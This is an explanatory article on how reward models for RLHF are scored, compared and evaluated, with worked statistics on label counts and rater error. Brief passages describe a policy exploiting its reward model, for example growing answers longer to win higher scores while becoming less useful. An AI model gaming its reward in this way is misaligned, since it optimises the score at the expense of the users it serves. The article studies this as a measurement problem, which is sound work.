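# The cost of comparing reward models by human judgement and the limits of fixed preference datasets

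## What a reward model does and what makes one better than another

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that should be higher for responses people prefer. Given two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", it might score one 2.0 and the other 0.5. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce responses people like. The training involves far more responses than people could rate, so the reward model rates them instead. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

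Many reward models are publicly available, and *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80. Anyone who builds a new one wants to know whether it is better than an existing one. Two common ways to find out are to pay people to judge a small set of cases, or to score both models on a fixed preference dataset, a set of cases chosen and labelled once that everybody reuses. The meaning of "better" depends on how the scores are used, and it determines what either method can establish.

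### Preference labels and the Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models begin as language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the default method, in which developers add a small layer that converts the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. That number is meaningless until the model is trained on preference labels.

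A person produces a preference label by reading a response pair (one prompt with two candidate responses) and recording which response is better. Some projects ask for more detail, such as how strong the preference is or a ranking of four or more responses. Most of these projects reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which usually discards the strength of the preference.

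Training then needs a rule that connects scores to labels. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 0.5, it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%, where 1.5 is the difference between the scores. Equal scores would give 50%. During training, the penalty for each response pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded label. If the person chose the first answer, the penalty is 0.20. If the person chose the second, it is 1.70, and training lowers the first score and raises the second.

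The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both gives 12.0 and 10.5, which still differ by 1.5 and give 82%. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change any predicted preference. The preference labels therefore don't determine the zero point of the scores. If reward model A gives a response 2.0 and reward model B gives the same response 12.0, those scores don't show which model rates the response more highly or which model is better.

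This causes trouble when reward models are combined. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own constants. It adds a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The scale also varies within a single reward model. *InfAlign* (2024) reports scores for 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, and the relation between a response's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt.

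### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If four responses score 0.3, 1.9, −0.4 and 1.2, the user gets the second. Doubling every score or adding 100 to each would make no difference, because only the order matters. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue on similar grounds that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, and that any transformation of the true reward that keeps the order is enough.

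RLHF makes heavier demands. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference labels and train a reward model, and finally run reinforcement learning on the language model, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then the cycle repeats, often for thousands of batches. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty from the score, and the quantity to maximise becomes the average of

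r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy generates response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from that copy. Zhao derives the ideal solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

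Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally probable at the start, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5. With β at 1, the ideal policy gives the first response a probability of 82%. Adding a constant to both scores still doesn't change this, but doubling them widens the gap to 3.0 and raises the probability to 95%. A developer could cancel a uniform doubling by doubling β. But if a reward model exaggerates some gaps and shrinks others, the trained policy comes out differently even when every ranking is right. Sun and Shen's standard therefore seems sufficient for best-of-n selection but somewhat too lenient for reinforcement learning.

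### Pairwise accuracy

Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable, so evaluators count correct rankings. Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled response pairs where the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Here are five invented pairs and two invented reward models.

| Pair | A: preferred response | A: other response | A correct? | B: preferred response | B: other response | B correct? |
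|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | yes | 41 | 38 | yes |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | yes | 52 | 30 | yes |
| 3 | −0.3 | 1.4 | no | 27 | 29 | no |
| 4 | 3.2 | −0.8 | yes | 33 | 47 | no |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | yes | 58 | 22 | yes |

Model A ranks four of the five pairs correctly, an accuracy of 80%, and model B ranks three correctly, or 60%. B's average score for the preferred responses is 42.2 and A's is 1.3, which is irrelevant. The count also ignores margins: A earns as much credit for pair 2, which it gets right by 0.2, as for pair 4, which it gets right by 4.0. (Five pairs are of course far too few to separate two real models.)

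A percentage like this makes sense only when compared with the score from random guessing and the highest attainable score. Random guessing gives 50%, and the highest attainable score is often well below 100% because people disagree. If 82% of people prefer one response, a reward model that always ranks it first will still contradict the label whenever the labeller belongs to the other 18%. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues put the highest attainable score on several older test sets at 60 to 70%, so 65% on such a set may be close to the best possible result.

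### Three meanings of "better"

Suppose A still agrees with human labels more often than B, by 80% to 60%, on several thousand pairs. A is then better in one sense, the one developers usually measure, because measuring it requires only a file of labelled pairs.

Developers want to know which reward model is better on their target distribution, which consists of the particular prompts they will use it on and a particular policy's responses to them. "Better" can mean closer agreement with people on that distribution. It can also mean better downstream performance, which is the quality of the responses that result when the reward model is used for selection or training. Downstream performance has to be measured separately. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends checking the trained policy with independent tests as well as with the reward model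 that trained it, since a policy can learn to exploit that model's scores.

A reward model's accuracy on a given test set can differ from its accuracy on the target distribution. Suppose a reward model ranks pairs of short answers correctly 75% of the time and pairs of long answers correctly 50% of the time. On a test set with nine short pairs for every long one, its accuracy is 72.5%. If the policy starts to produce long answers nine times out of ten, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses is 52.5%, barely above chance.

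High accuracy on the target distribution doesn't guarantee good output either. Suppose a reward model ranks ten responses to a prompt, ordering nine of them perfectly but placing the worst at the top. Of the 45 possible pairs, it gets the nine that involve the worst response wrong and the other 36 right. Its pairwise accuracy is 80%, but best-of-10 selection returns the worst response, so picking at random would do better. This is an extreme case, but it shows why an average over pairs can miss errors at the top of the ranking, where selection takes place.

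In reinforcement learning, there is a different reason why better accuracy may not fully translate into better results. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares two rewards on tasks with known answers, where the policy generated eight answers per group. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, and neither reward gave the policy much usable signal, so the more accurate reward could show its advantage only in the remaining 43%. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, note that several studies have questioned whether accuracy on fixed datasets tracks downstream performance at all.

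### New prompts and new responses

Generalisation is how well a reward model judges prompts and responses from the target distribution that were not in its training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) distinguishes "prompt shift", where the prompts differ from those in training, from "response shift", where the prompts are of the same kind but the responses come from a different source.

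*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. The researchers took a reward model for summaries, trained on English text, and machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the original English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. Translating the responses reduced accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the study tested one small reward model on one task, and translation is a crude substitute for the shifts that occur in use. When the researchers scrambled the prompts completely, accuracy fell less than they expected, which suggests that this reward model's scores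 depended little on the prompt.

Two reward models can also perform about equally on data from their training source but differently on other data, so a test that uses only the training source can miss the difference. Lin and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, whose scores come from the probabilities of a policy trained directly on preference labels. The ordinary model won 52% of the comparisons on held-out data from the training source, practically a tie, but more than 90% on data from other sources.

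Developers can partly avoid new prompts by collecting labels on the prompts they expect. New responses are harder to avoid because each reinforcement learning update changes which responses the policy is likely to generate, while the labels cover responses from earlier policies. Even if the prompts never change, the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text it was trained on.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the average error of a reward model's scores on the current policy's responses. This error is at most the root-mean-square error on the training distribution multiplied by a coverage coefficient, which is 1 when the prompts and responses in the training data have the same distribution as those the policy induces, and grows as the two distributions separate. The coefficient is no larger than the product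 of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. If the only change is that long answers go from 10% of responses to 90%, as in the example above, the coefficient is about 2.8. The bound is a worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller. It also requires the training distribution to cover everything the policy might generate, and the error is measured against a true reward that nobody can observe directly.

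The problem is worse than drift alone, because the policy moves towards whatever scores well, including answers the reward model scores highly by mistake. In Zhao's example, labellers often prefer detailed answers because the short ones omit something important, and a reward model may learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality. The policy then generates longer and longer answers that score higher but are less useful. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces the problem to the mismatch between a fixed reward model and a changing policy, and proposes feeding the policy's internal states into the reward model during training.

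This kind of decay is a risk but not a certainty. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the proposed reward did not decay over 25,600 responses per training run from a changing policy, and its average never exceeded the true share of correct answers. The experimenters could check this because every task had an answer key. Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so the equivalent check requires fresh preference labels on the policy's latest responses.

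## The three-stage comparison on a small set judged by people

Luo and colleagues describe how researchers usually compare reward models on new data. The experimenter chooses a small dataset, runs each reward model on it, and has people evaluate the outputs. The reward model with the highest average rating wins. Luo and colleagues present this procedure briefly, as background to their own proposal, and object that it is laborious, expensive and hard to scale. They don't specify what people rate, although that choice affects the cost and sometimes the result.

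### The choices at each stage

To build the dataset, the experimenter selects a small set of prompts from a large supply and chooses which language models will write two or more responses to each. The prompts can come from existing test sets, real users, or a language model that rewrites existing prompts. Luo and colleagues took prompts from six public test sets, covering subjects including school maths, programming and general knowledge, and rewrote them so that they were less likely to have appeared in a reward model's training data. For each prompt, they drew five models at random from a pool of 20 to write the responses. Responses from different models probably vary more in quality than several responses from one model, which makes the pairs easier to rank. But a developer who wants to train a particular policy would learn more from that policy's own responses.

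Three reward models can rate four responses to each of 100 prompts, giving 1,200 scores, without any human work. The experimenter still has to decide whether to compare the scores within each pair, keep the top-scoring response, or use the reward model to train a policy.

The human evaluation involves the most choices, including who the raters are, how many of them judge each case, what they see and what "better" means. Luo and colleagues used a language model as the judge for their main results, and checked it against the majority vote of three natural language processing researchers on 200 response pairs. Their instructions to the model judge list seven criteria, including conciseness and depth. Improving a response on one of these can easily make it worse on the other, so two careful raters could follow the same list and disagree. The evaluation also needs a rule for ties. Luo and colleagues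 told the model judge to choose one of the two responses, even though their description of the method allows that neither may be better.

### From image classifiers to language models

The procedure is older than reward models. *I AM GOING MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-step method for comparing image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "church" or "fountain", and credits it to a 2003 work by Burnham and Anderson. The experimenter picks a set of images, people record the correct category of each one, and the classifier that gets the most categories right wins. Because people don't need to see a classifier's answers to label the images, the labels don't depend on which classifiers are being compared, and a classifier built five years later can be tested on the same set.

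In their own experiment with 11 classifiers, Wang and colleagues instead asked people two yes-or-no questions about each image: whether it contained what one classifier had predicted, and whether it contained what the other had predicted. These questions are easier than choosing the right category from a long list, but the answers are less useful for judging other classifiers later. If one classifier predicts "church", the other predicts "fountain" and both are wrong, nobody records what the picture shows. People then have to answer a new question to judge a third classifier that predicts "castle".

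Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, applied the approach to language models, whose prompts often have no single correct answer. They compared eight models in four areas: scientific knowledge, maths, writing and coding. For each pair of models, an algorithm selected 10 prompts per area on which the two responses differed greatly. Thirteen postgraduate volunteers with a background in computer science and engineering read the prompts with both responses, and chose the better response or declared a tie. The eight models form 28 pairs, so each area needed 280 comparisons. Because people judged the models' responses against each other, adding a ninth model would require 80 new comparisons per area, 10 with each of the existing eight.

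Feng and two co-authors also worked on Luo and colleagues' paper, which may explain its wording. Asking people to evaluate outputs makes sense for a language model, which produces text, but not for a reward model, which produces a number that people can't rate.

### Two readings of the procedure

There are two sensible ways to fill this gap. In reading A, people label response pairs, the experimenter checks each reward model's scores against the labels, and the "average rating" is pairwise accuracy. In reading B, people rate the responses that a reward model led to, either its best-of-n picks or the responses of a policy trained with it, and the "average rating" is the average of their ratings.

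Luo and colleagues' description of the standard procedure sounds more like reading B, since people evaluate outputs and their "subjective rating" is averaged. Their own method, which tests reward models on cases where the models disagree, follows reading A. The judge chooses the better of two responses, and a reward model earns a point if it preferred the same response and its rival didn't. According to one sentence in the paper, the judge also sees the reward models' outputs, but the printed instructions include only the question and the two responses. The printed version is better because seeing the scores might sway the judge.

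An invented example shows how the readings differ. Three reward models, X, Y and Z, score three responses to each of four prompts. For each prompt, a is the response people like most, b the next and c the least.

| Prompt | X's scores for a, b, c | Y's scores for a, b, c | Z's scores for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1, 1.4, 0.2 | 61, 35, 48 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.8, 0.7, −0.5 | 57, 22, 30 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.8 |
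| 3 | 1.1, 1.6, 0.4 | 70, 41, 52 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9, 1.3, −0.2 | 44, 19, 38 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 |

In reading A, people label the three pairs for each prompt, 12 pairs in all, and the experimenter counts how many each reward model ranks correctly. In reading B with best-of-3 selection, people rate each reward model's picks on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly, out of 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
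| Pairwise accuracy | 83% | 67% | 58% |
| Best-of-3 picks | 1a, 2a, 3b, 4b | 1a, 2a, 3a, 4a | 1a, 2c, 3b, 4c |
| People's ratings of the picks | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 5, 1, 4, 2 |
| Average rating | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

X wins in reading A and Y wins in reading B. Y puts b and c in the wrong order on every prompt, so it gets four pairs wrong, but this doesn't affect its picks. X makes only two mistakes, but both are at the top of the ranking. Both results are correct, but reading B is the relevant one if the developer plans to use best-of-3 selection on prompts like these.

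The rule for ties can matter too. Suppose people had found 3a and 3b equally good and the experimenter had dropped that pair. X would then have 10 correct out of 11, and Y and Z would have 7 each, so Y would no longer lead Z in reading A.

The readings also differ when someone builds a fourth reward model, W. In reading A, W scores the same 12 responses and the experimenter compares its scores with the 12 existing labels, so people don't have to make any new judgements. In reading B, people have rated only the eight responses that X, Y or Z picked. If W picks 1b, which nobody has rated, the experimenter has to go back to the raters. If W is instead used to train a policy, that policy would write four new responses, and people would have to judge all of them.

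### A study in which people labelled the responses

*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CheemsBench, a test set for Chinese reward models that follows reading A. Of its 2,492 prompts, 1,146 come from public datasets and 1,346 are real instructions written by people. Each prompt has five responses drawn from a pool of 12 language models. Some of these models were weak in Chinese and produced partly garbled text, so annotators discarded responses with large meaningless passages but kept those with only minor slips into another language.

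The annotators compared three responses at a time, in five tasks per prompt. The first task covered responses 1, 2 and 3, the next covered 2, 3 and 4, and so on round to 5, 1 and 2. Every response therefore appears in three tasks, and each of the ten possible pairs appears in at least one. The tasks went to different annotators, who worked independently. The full set comes to about 12,460 three-way judgements.

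The annotators sometimes contradicted each other. In the paper's illustration, one annotator finds responses 2 and 3 equally good and another prefers 3. The researchers' algorithm draws an arrow from the better response to the worse one for each judgement, then merges any responses whose arrows form a circle into a tie. It repeats the merging until no circles remain. In the illustration, response 1 comes first, 2 and 3 share second place, and 4 and 5 share last place. Tied pairs don't count in the test, so eight of the ten pairs remain. Across the whole benchmark there are 17,600 usable pairs, or about seven per prompt.

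This gives a consistent ranking without anyone deciding which annotator was right. But the pairs dropped as ties probably include many of those that were hardest to judge, so a reward model's accuracy on CheemsBench may overstate how often it would agree with people on all ten pairs.

Wen and colleagues report pairwise accuracy and a stricter measure, exact match, which is the share of prompts where the reward model orders every labelled pair correctly. The best existing reward model they tested, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had an accuracy of about 75% on both kinds of prompt but an exact match of 33% on the public prompts and 31% on the human instructions. Exact match isn't a substitute for reading B, though. In the invented example, Y always misorders b and c, so its exact match is 0%, yet it picks the best response to every prompt.

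Once Wen and colleagues had the labels, they could reuse them without collecting more human judgements. They used CheemsBench to test existing reward models. They also trained new reward models on 13 preference datasets and scored those on CheemsBench to find out which datasets were most useful.

### A study in which people judged the picks

Wen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that follows reading B. They had the language model Qwen2-72B-Instruct write a baseline response and 32 more responses to each of 87 Chinese prompts that weren't in CheemsBench. People gave each of the 32 a 1 if it was better than the baseline and a −1 if it wasn't, so a tie counted as a loss. For each of 26 reward models, the researchers then took the response it scored highest on each prompt and calculated how often these responses beat the baseline.

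The design avoids most of the human judging that reading B usually requires. Judging all 32 responses to all 87 prompts takes 2,784 judgements. Judging only the responses picked by the 26 reward models would have taken at most 2,262 (87 times 26), and fewer wherever two models picked the same response. The researchers therefore collected somewhat more judgements, but these also cover any later reward model that picks from the same 32 responses. For a comparison of just two reward models, judging only their picks would be better, because it would take at most 174 judgements.

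This works only because every candidate response exists before the reward models score it. A trained policy's responses don't exist until training is over. To compare two reward models by the policies they produce, a developer could train one policy with each and then use Feng and colleagues' format, in which people read both policies' responses to a prompt and choose the better one or declare a tie.

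Besides the reward model, the penalty strength β, the number of updates and luck all affect the trained policy, so two policies trained with the same reward model could get different ratings. The experimenter can use the same settings for every reward model, but settings that suit one may not suit another. Training several policies with each reward model would show how much luck matters, but people would have to judge responses from every policy.

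### Large sets and small sets

Feng and colleagues note that human evaluation of a large set of cases takes a great deal of money and time, while a small set suffers from "pronounced sampling bias". Much of what they mean is more precisely called sampling error, the chance variation from drawing one small set of prompts instead of another. Sampling error shrinks as the set grows, but bias comes from how the experimenter chooses the prompts, so a larger set chosen in the same way will have it too.

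The invented example is small enough to show sampling error directly. On all four prompts together, the reward models rank X, Y, Z under reading A. Suppose the budget covered only two of the four prompts. Only two of the six possible pairs (prompts 2 and 3, or prompts 2 and 4) give the same ranking. The other four pairs all produce a tie, and with prompts 1 and 3, X and Z tie for first and Y comes last.

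The same thing happens with real models. In one test, Feng and colleagues had people compare seven language models on a small random selection of maths prompts. They then checked the ranking against the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a large test of school maths with known answers. OpenChat-3.5 was second on GSM8K but fifth in the human comparison. Three models were within five percentage points of each other on GSM8K, so some reordering was likely, but OpenChat-3.5 also fell behind a model that scored 17 points lower.

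That was a single draw, so it can't show how often rankings go wrong. Luo and colleagues repeated a similar exercise five times with ten reward models, drawing ten response pairs at random for each pair of reward models. The rankings varied much more from run to run than when the researchers chose response pairs on which the reward models disagreed. Ruan, Pu and colleagues describe the same problem for text-generation systems in general, where researchers save money by having people rate a small subset of the data, and different subsets lead to different rankings.

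Bias can be just as serious in a small set. When Feng and colleagues tried an alternative rule for choosing ten writing prompts, based on the probabilities the models assign to words, nine of the ten involved poetry. A comparison on those prompts would mostly measure which model writes better poems, and another hundred prompts chosen by the same rule might not help. Raters can also be biased. In the writing tests, people tended to prefer long and detailed responses. The top-ranked model averaged 455 words and the bottom-ranked one 221. Readers who wanted brief responses might have ranked the models differently.

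The dilemma is worse in reading B, where each new trained policy needs its own judgements, so an experimenter with many reward models to compare is under constant pressure to keep the set small. Luo and colleagues' complaint about expense and scale is fair in that reading. In reading A, the experimenter pays for labelling once and can afford a larger set if it will serve to compare many reward models. But saving the labels for reuse turns them into a fixed preference dataset, so the small-set comparison in reading A has an advantage over a fixed dataset only if the experimenter collects new labels, on prompts and responses that match the intended use.

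## How many human labels a comparison needs

The number of new labels needed to tell two reward models apart depends on how much the models differ in quality, how often they disagree and how reliably people label. Comparing two good reward models usually takes hundreds or thousands of labelled response pairs. Luo and colleagues got unstable rankings from ten random pairs per comparison.

### Why only discordant pairs matter

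Suppose reward model A is 80% accurate on the target distribution and reward model B is 77% accurate. Both score the same 100 labelled response pairs, and A happens to get exactly 80 right and B exactly 77.

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 71 | 9 |
| A wrong | 6 | 14 |

The 71 pairs that both models get right and the 14 that both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores. A's lead of three comes from the other 15, of which A gets nine right and B gets six. These are the discordant pairs, on which the two models prefer different responses. Each pair has only two responses, so if there are no ties, exactly one model matches the label. The experimenter can therefore run both models to find the discordant pairs before anyone labels anything.

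The standard test here, McNemar's test from 1947, uses only the discordant pairs. If a fair coin decided each of them, the chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to six works out to about 61%, so these 100 labels are practically no evidence that A is better.

*Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026), a paper on clinical trials, notes that the test's power depends directly on how the discordant pairs split, and only indirectly on the overall difference. A's three-point lead comes from a 60:40 split. If the models disagreed on only 6% of pairs, the same lead would require a 75:25 split, which is much easier to distinguish from chance.

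### The sample-size formula

Let q be the discordant share and d the true difference in accuracy. Each response pair gets a value of 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average value is d. The squared value is 1 on discordant pairs and 0 on the rest, so it averages q, and the variance is q − d². With n randomly chosen pairs, the standard error of the measured difference is the square root of (q − d²)/n. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same expression for the variance and shows that two other common methods lead to practically the same test.

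At 95% confidence, the experimenter declares a winner if the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the measured one below the line half the time. To find a winner 80% of the time, which is the usual standard for statistical power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

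n = 7.84 · (q − d²) / d²

For A and B, q is 0.15 and d is 0.03, so n is 7.84 × 0.1491 / 0.0009, or about 1,300 labelled pairs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses an equivalent formula and checks it on three pairs of real language models. In 1,000 random samples of the size the formula gave for each pair, the test detected the difference 80 to 83% of the time.

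The numbers in this table are arithmetic from the formula.

| True difference | Pairs needed if q = 10% | Pairs needed if q = 15% | Pairs needed if q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 930 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 23,500 |

Halving the difference between two reward models roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. This is the main reason small sets rarely separate good reward models, since the gaps between models tend to shrink as they improve. With 100 random pairs, the chance of a significant result in A's favour would be only about 12%. B would come out ahead in about 18% of such sets, and the two would tie in another 8%. These three figures come from a calculation using a normal approximation. With 100 pairs and q at 15%, the true difference would have to be about ten points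 for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of discordant pairs needed when that number is small. For a 75:25 split it gives about 24, whereas *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for fairness, gives about 30 using an exact version of McNemar's test.

Wang's rule of thumb, based on many comparisons between language models, is that the variance is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. At 80% accuracy that gives 0.16, close to the 0.149 in the example. But Wang's models were answering questions, and much of the variance came from the same model giving different answers on different attempts. Most reward models return the same score every time, so the rule may not apply to them. The experimenter doesn't need it anyway, because running both reward models on unlabelled pairs gives q directly.

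### What the published guidance recommends

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that anyone comparing two models on the same questions analyse the differences question by question, report a standard error, and calculate in advance the smallest difference the test can detect. Its worked example, also for a three-point difference, requires about 969 questions rather than 1,300 because it assumes a variance of 0.111.

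Using the same response pairs for both models saves a lot of labels. If the experimenter tested A and B on separate random sets, each set would need about 2,900 pairs (arithmetic), because one set might happen to be easier. Kotawala found a similar saving in 40 comparisons of language models, where the paired formula typically required less than half as many questions as a formula that ignored the pairing. However, three of the five formulas and software tools that Kotawala tried give half the correct number if the user applies a common shortcut for paired data. In one example, the shortcut gave 515 questions instead of 1,028.

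Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two models are equally good, since a test with too few pairs will usually find none. Showing that they are practically equal, meaning within two points of each other, takes a separate calculation. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for this that requires about 2,300 pairs if q is 15%. That seems too low, because the formula adds 0.84 standard errors for 80% power, but the measured difference can fall outside the two-point margin in either direction, so the true power is about 60%. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives the intended 80% and raises the number to about 3,200 (arithmetic).

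### Labelling only the discordant pairs

A and B agree on about 1,105 of the 1,300 pairs needed to compare them. Labelling those pairs doesn't change the measured difference, so labelling only the other 195 gives the same result with 15% of the labels.

Suppose the experimenter has 10,000 unlabelled response pairs from the target distribution. Both reward models score all of them and disagree on 1,500, so q is 15%. The experimenter draws 195 of the 1,500 at random and has people label them. If A is right on 117, or 60%, the estimated difference is 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.40), or three percentage points. The standard error is about 1.05 percentage points, nearly the same as from labelling 1,300 random pairs.

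The estimate is unbiased because every discordant pair is equally likely to be selected, so on average A's share of wins in the sample equals its share among all 1,500. This would not hold if the experimenter picked the pairs where the models' scores differed most.

Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, confirm that labelling only the items on which two classifiers disagree settles which is more accurate, but show that it may not settle other measures. In their example, two classifiers disagree on three items out of ten. Even after people label all three, either classifier could have the higher F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, depending on the labels of the other seven. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) reports 108 comparisons of classifiers, in which the disagreements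 made up 21% of the items on average. Labelling them always settled which model was more accurate, as the algebra guarantees, but never settled which model's confidence was the better guide to its own errors.

A similar problem arises when reward models are compared by exact match, the stricter measure that Wen and colleagues reported. If A and B agree on four pairs for a prompt and disagree on the fifth, the one that is right on the fifth gets an exact match only if it is also right on the other four, so people would have to label those four as well.

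Labelling only discordant pairs also leaves each model's overall accuracy unknown. A three-point lead could mean 80% against 77% or 55% against 52%, and a developer might not want to use either model in the second case. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* addresses this for models with yes-or-no outputs by assuming that the older model performs as well on the new data as it did before. That assumption is reasonable for a routine update, but not for studying generalisation, which includes testing whether the older model still performs as well.

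The labels are also less reusable. A third reward model, C, will disagree with A on some pairs where A and B agreed, and nobody has labelled those. If the experimenter has all three models from the start, the extra work is modest. Whenever the three don't all agree, one disagrees with the other two, so the pair is discordant in exactly two of the three comparisons. If any two models disagree on 15% of pairs, then 22.5% of pairs are discordant in at least one comparison, and people would label about 290 out of 1,300 pairs. The saving gradually disappears as more models are compared.

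### The effect of mistaken labels

So far every label has been correct. Suppose instead that each rater picks the worse response with probability e, whichever response that is, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the share of pairs on which they agree is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

which rearranges to 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)². An experimenter can't observe e directly, but can measure a by having two people label the same pairs.

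Mistaken labels don't change how often the reward models disagree, but they shrink the measured difference. Each rater mistake on a discordant pair gives the win to the wrong model, so the expected difference falls from d to (1 − 2e)d. Because n is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference, the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about 1/(2a − 1)².

If raters agree on 63% of pairs, e is about 24.5%. A's measured accuracy falls from 80% to about 65%, B's falls from 77% to about 64%, and the gap shrinks from three points to about one and a half. The experimenter now needs about 5,000 random pairs instead of 1,300, or about 750 discordant pairs instead of 195. Even a perfect reward model would score only about 75%, because it would contradict every mistaken label. (All of these figures are arithmetic.)

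The experimenter could ask three people to judge each pair and take the majority. If each person had the same error rate as before, the majority would be wrong about 15% of the time, and the number of discordant pairs needed would fall from about 750 to 400. But that would take 1,200 judgements, so judging 750 pairs once each is a better use of the same raters. Three judgements per pair make more sense if response pairs are scarce, or if the experimenter wants to know how accurate a reward model is, because they would raise the highest attainable score from about 75% to 85%.

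### Where the error model fails

The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, which is unlikely. In an extreme case, raters would always be right on 26% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two raters would still agree on 63% of pairs (26% plus half of 74%), but a perfect reward model would score 63% instead of 75%, because it can't predict random choices. At 63% agreement, the ceiling could therefore lie between 63% and 75%, depending on how difficulty varies across pairs. This may partly explain why Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling for several older test sets at 60 to 70%.

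Uneven difficulty probably matters more for discordant pairs. Two good reward models are likely to agree on the clear cases and disagree on the close ones, where people are also least reliable. If raters agree on 63% of all pairs but only 55% of the discordant ones, the experimenter needs about 2,000 discordant pairs instead of 750 (arithmetic). An experimenter who plans to label only discordant pairs should therefore measure rater agreement on a sample of them.

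Raters' mistakes may also be correlated. Suppose all raters prefer the longer response on the same 20% of pairs even though the shorter one is better, and are right on the rest. They would agree on every pair, so their labels would look perfect. A reward model with the same bias towards length would score 100%, and a perfect one would score 80%. More labels would make the experimenter more confident that the biased model is better.

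Disagreement of taste is different because nobody has made a mistake when, for example, 60% of people prefer a detailed answer and 40% prefer a brief one. A developer who wants one reward model for everybody may decide to follow the majority. The minority's labels then act like errors in the formula, and the sample size still holds. But it would be odd to call them errors when reporting the result, because a reward model that always picks the majority's choice can get a perfect score and still pick the wrong answer for 40% of users.

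### How often people agree in practice

For *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors labelled the same 50 response pairs in each of two tasks. Each pair consisted of a response from a trained language model and a reference response. The two raters agreed on 80% of the pairs for helpfulness and 60% for summaries. The summary rate matches the 63% agreement in a well-known set of helpfulness labels that Anthropic published in 2022, but the helpfulness rate is well above it, even allowing for the small sample. Banerjee and colleagues write that both rates match.

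Fifty pairs give only a rough estimate of agreement. The 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91% for helpfulness and from about 46% to 74% for summaries (arithmetic). The interval for summaries includes 50%, the agreement expected by chance, so the number of labels needed for summaries could be about twice what it would be if labels had no errors, or many times more.

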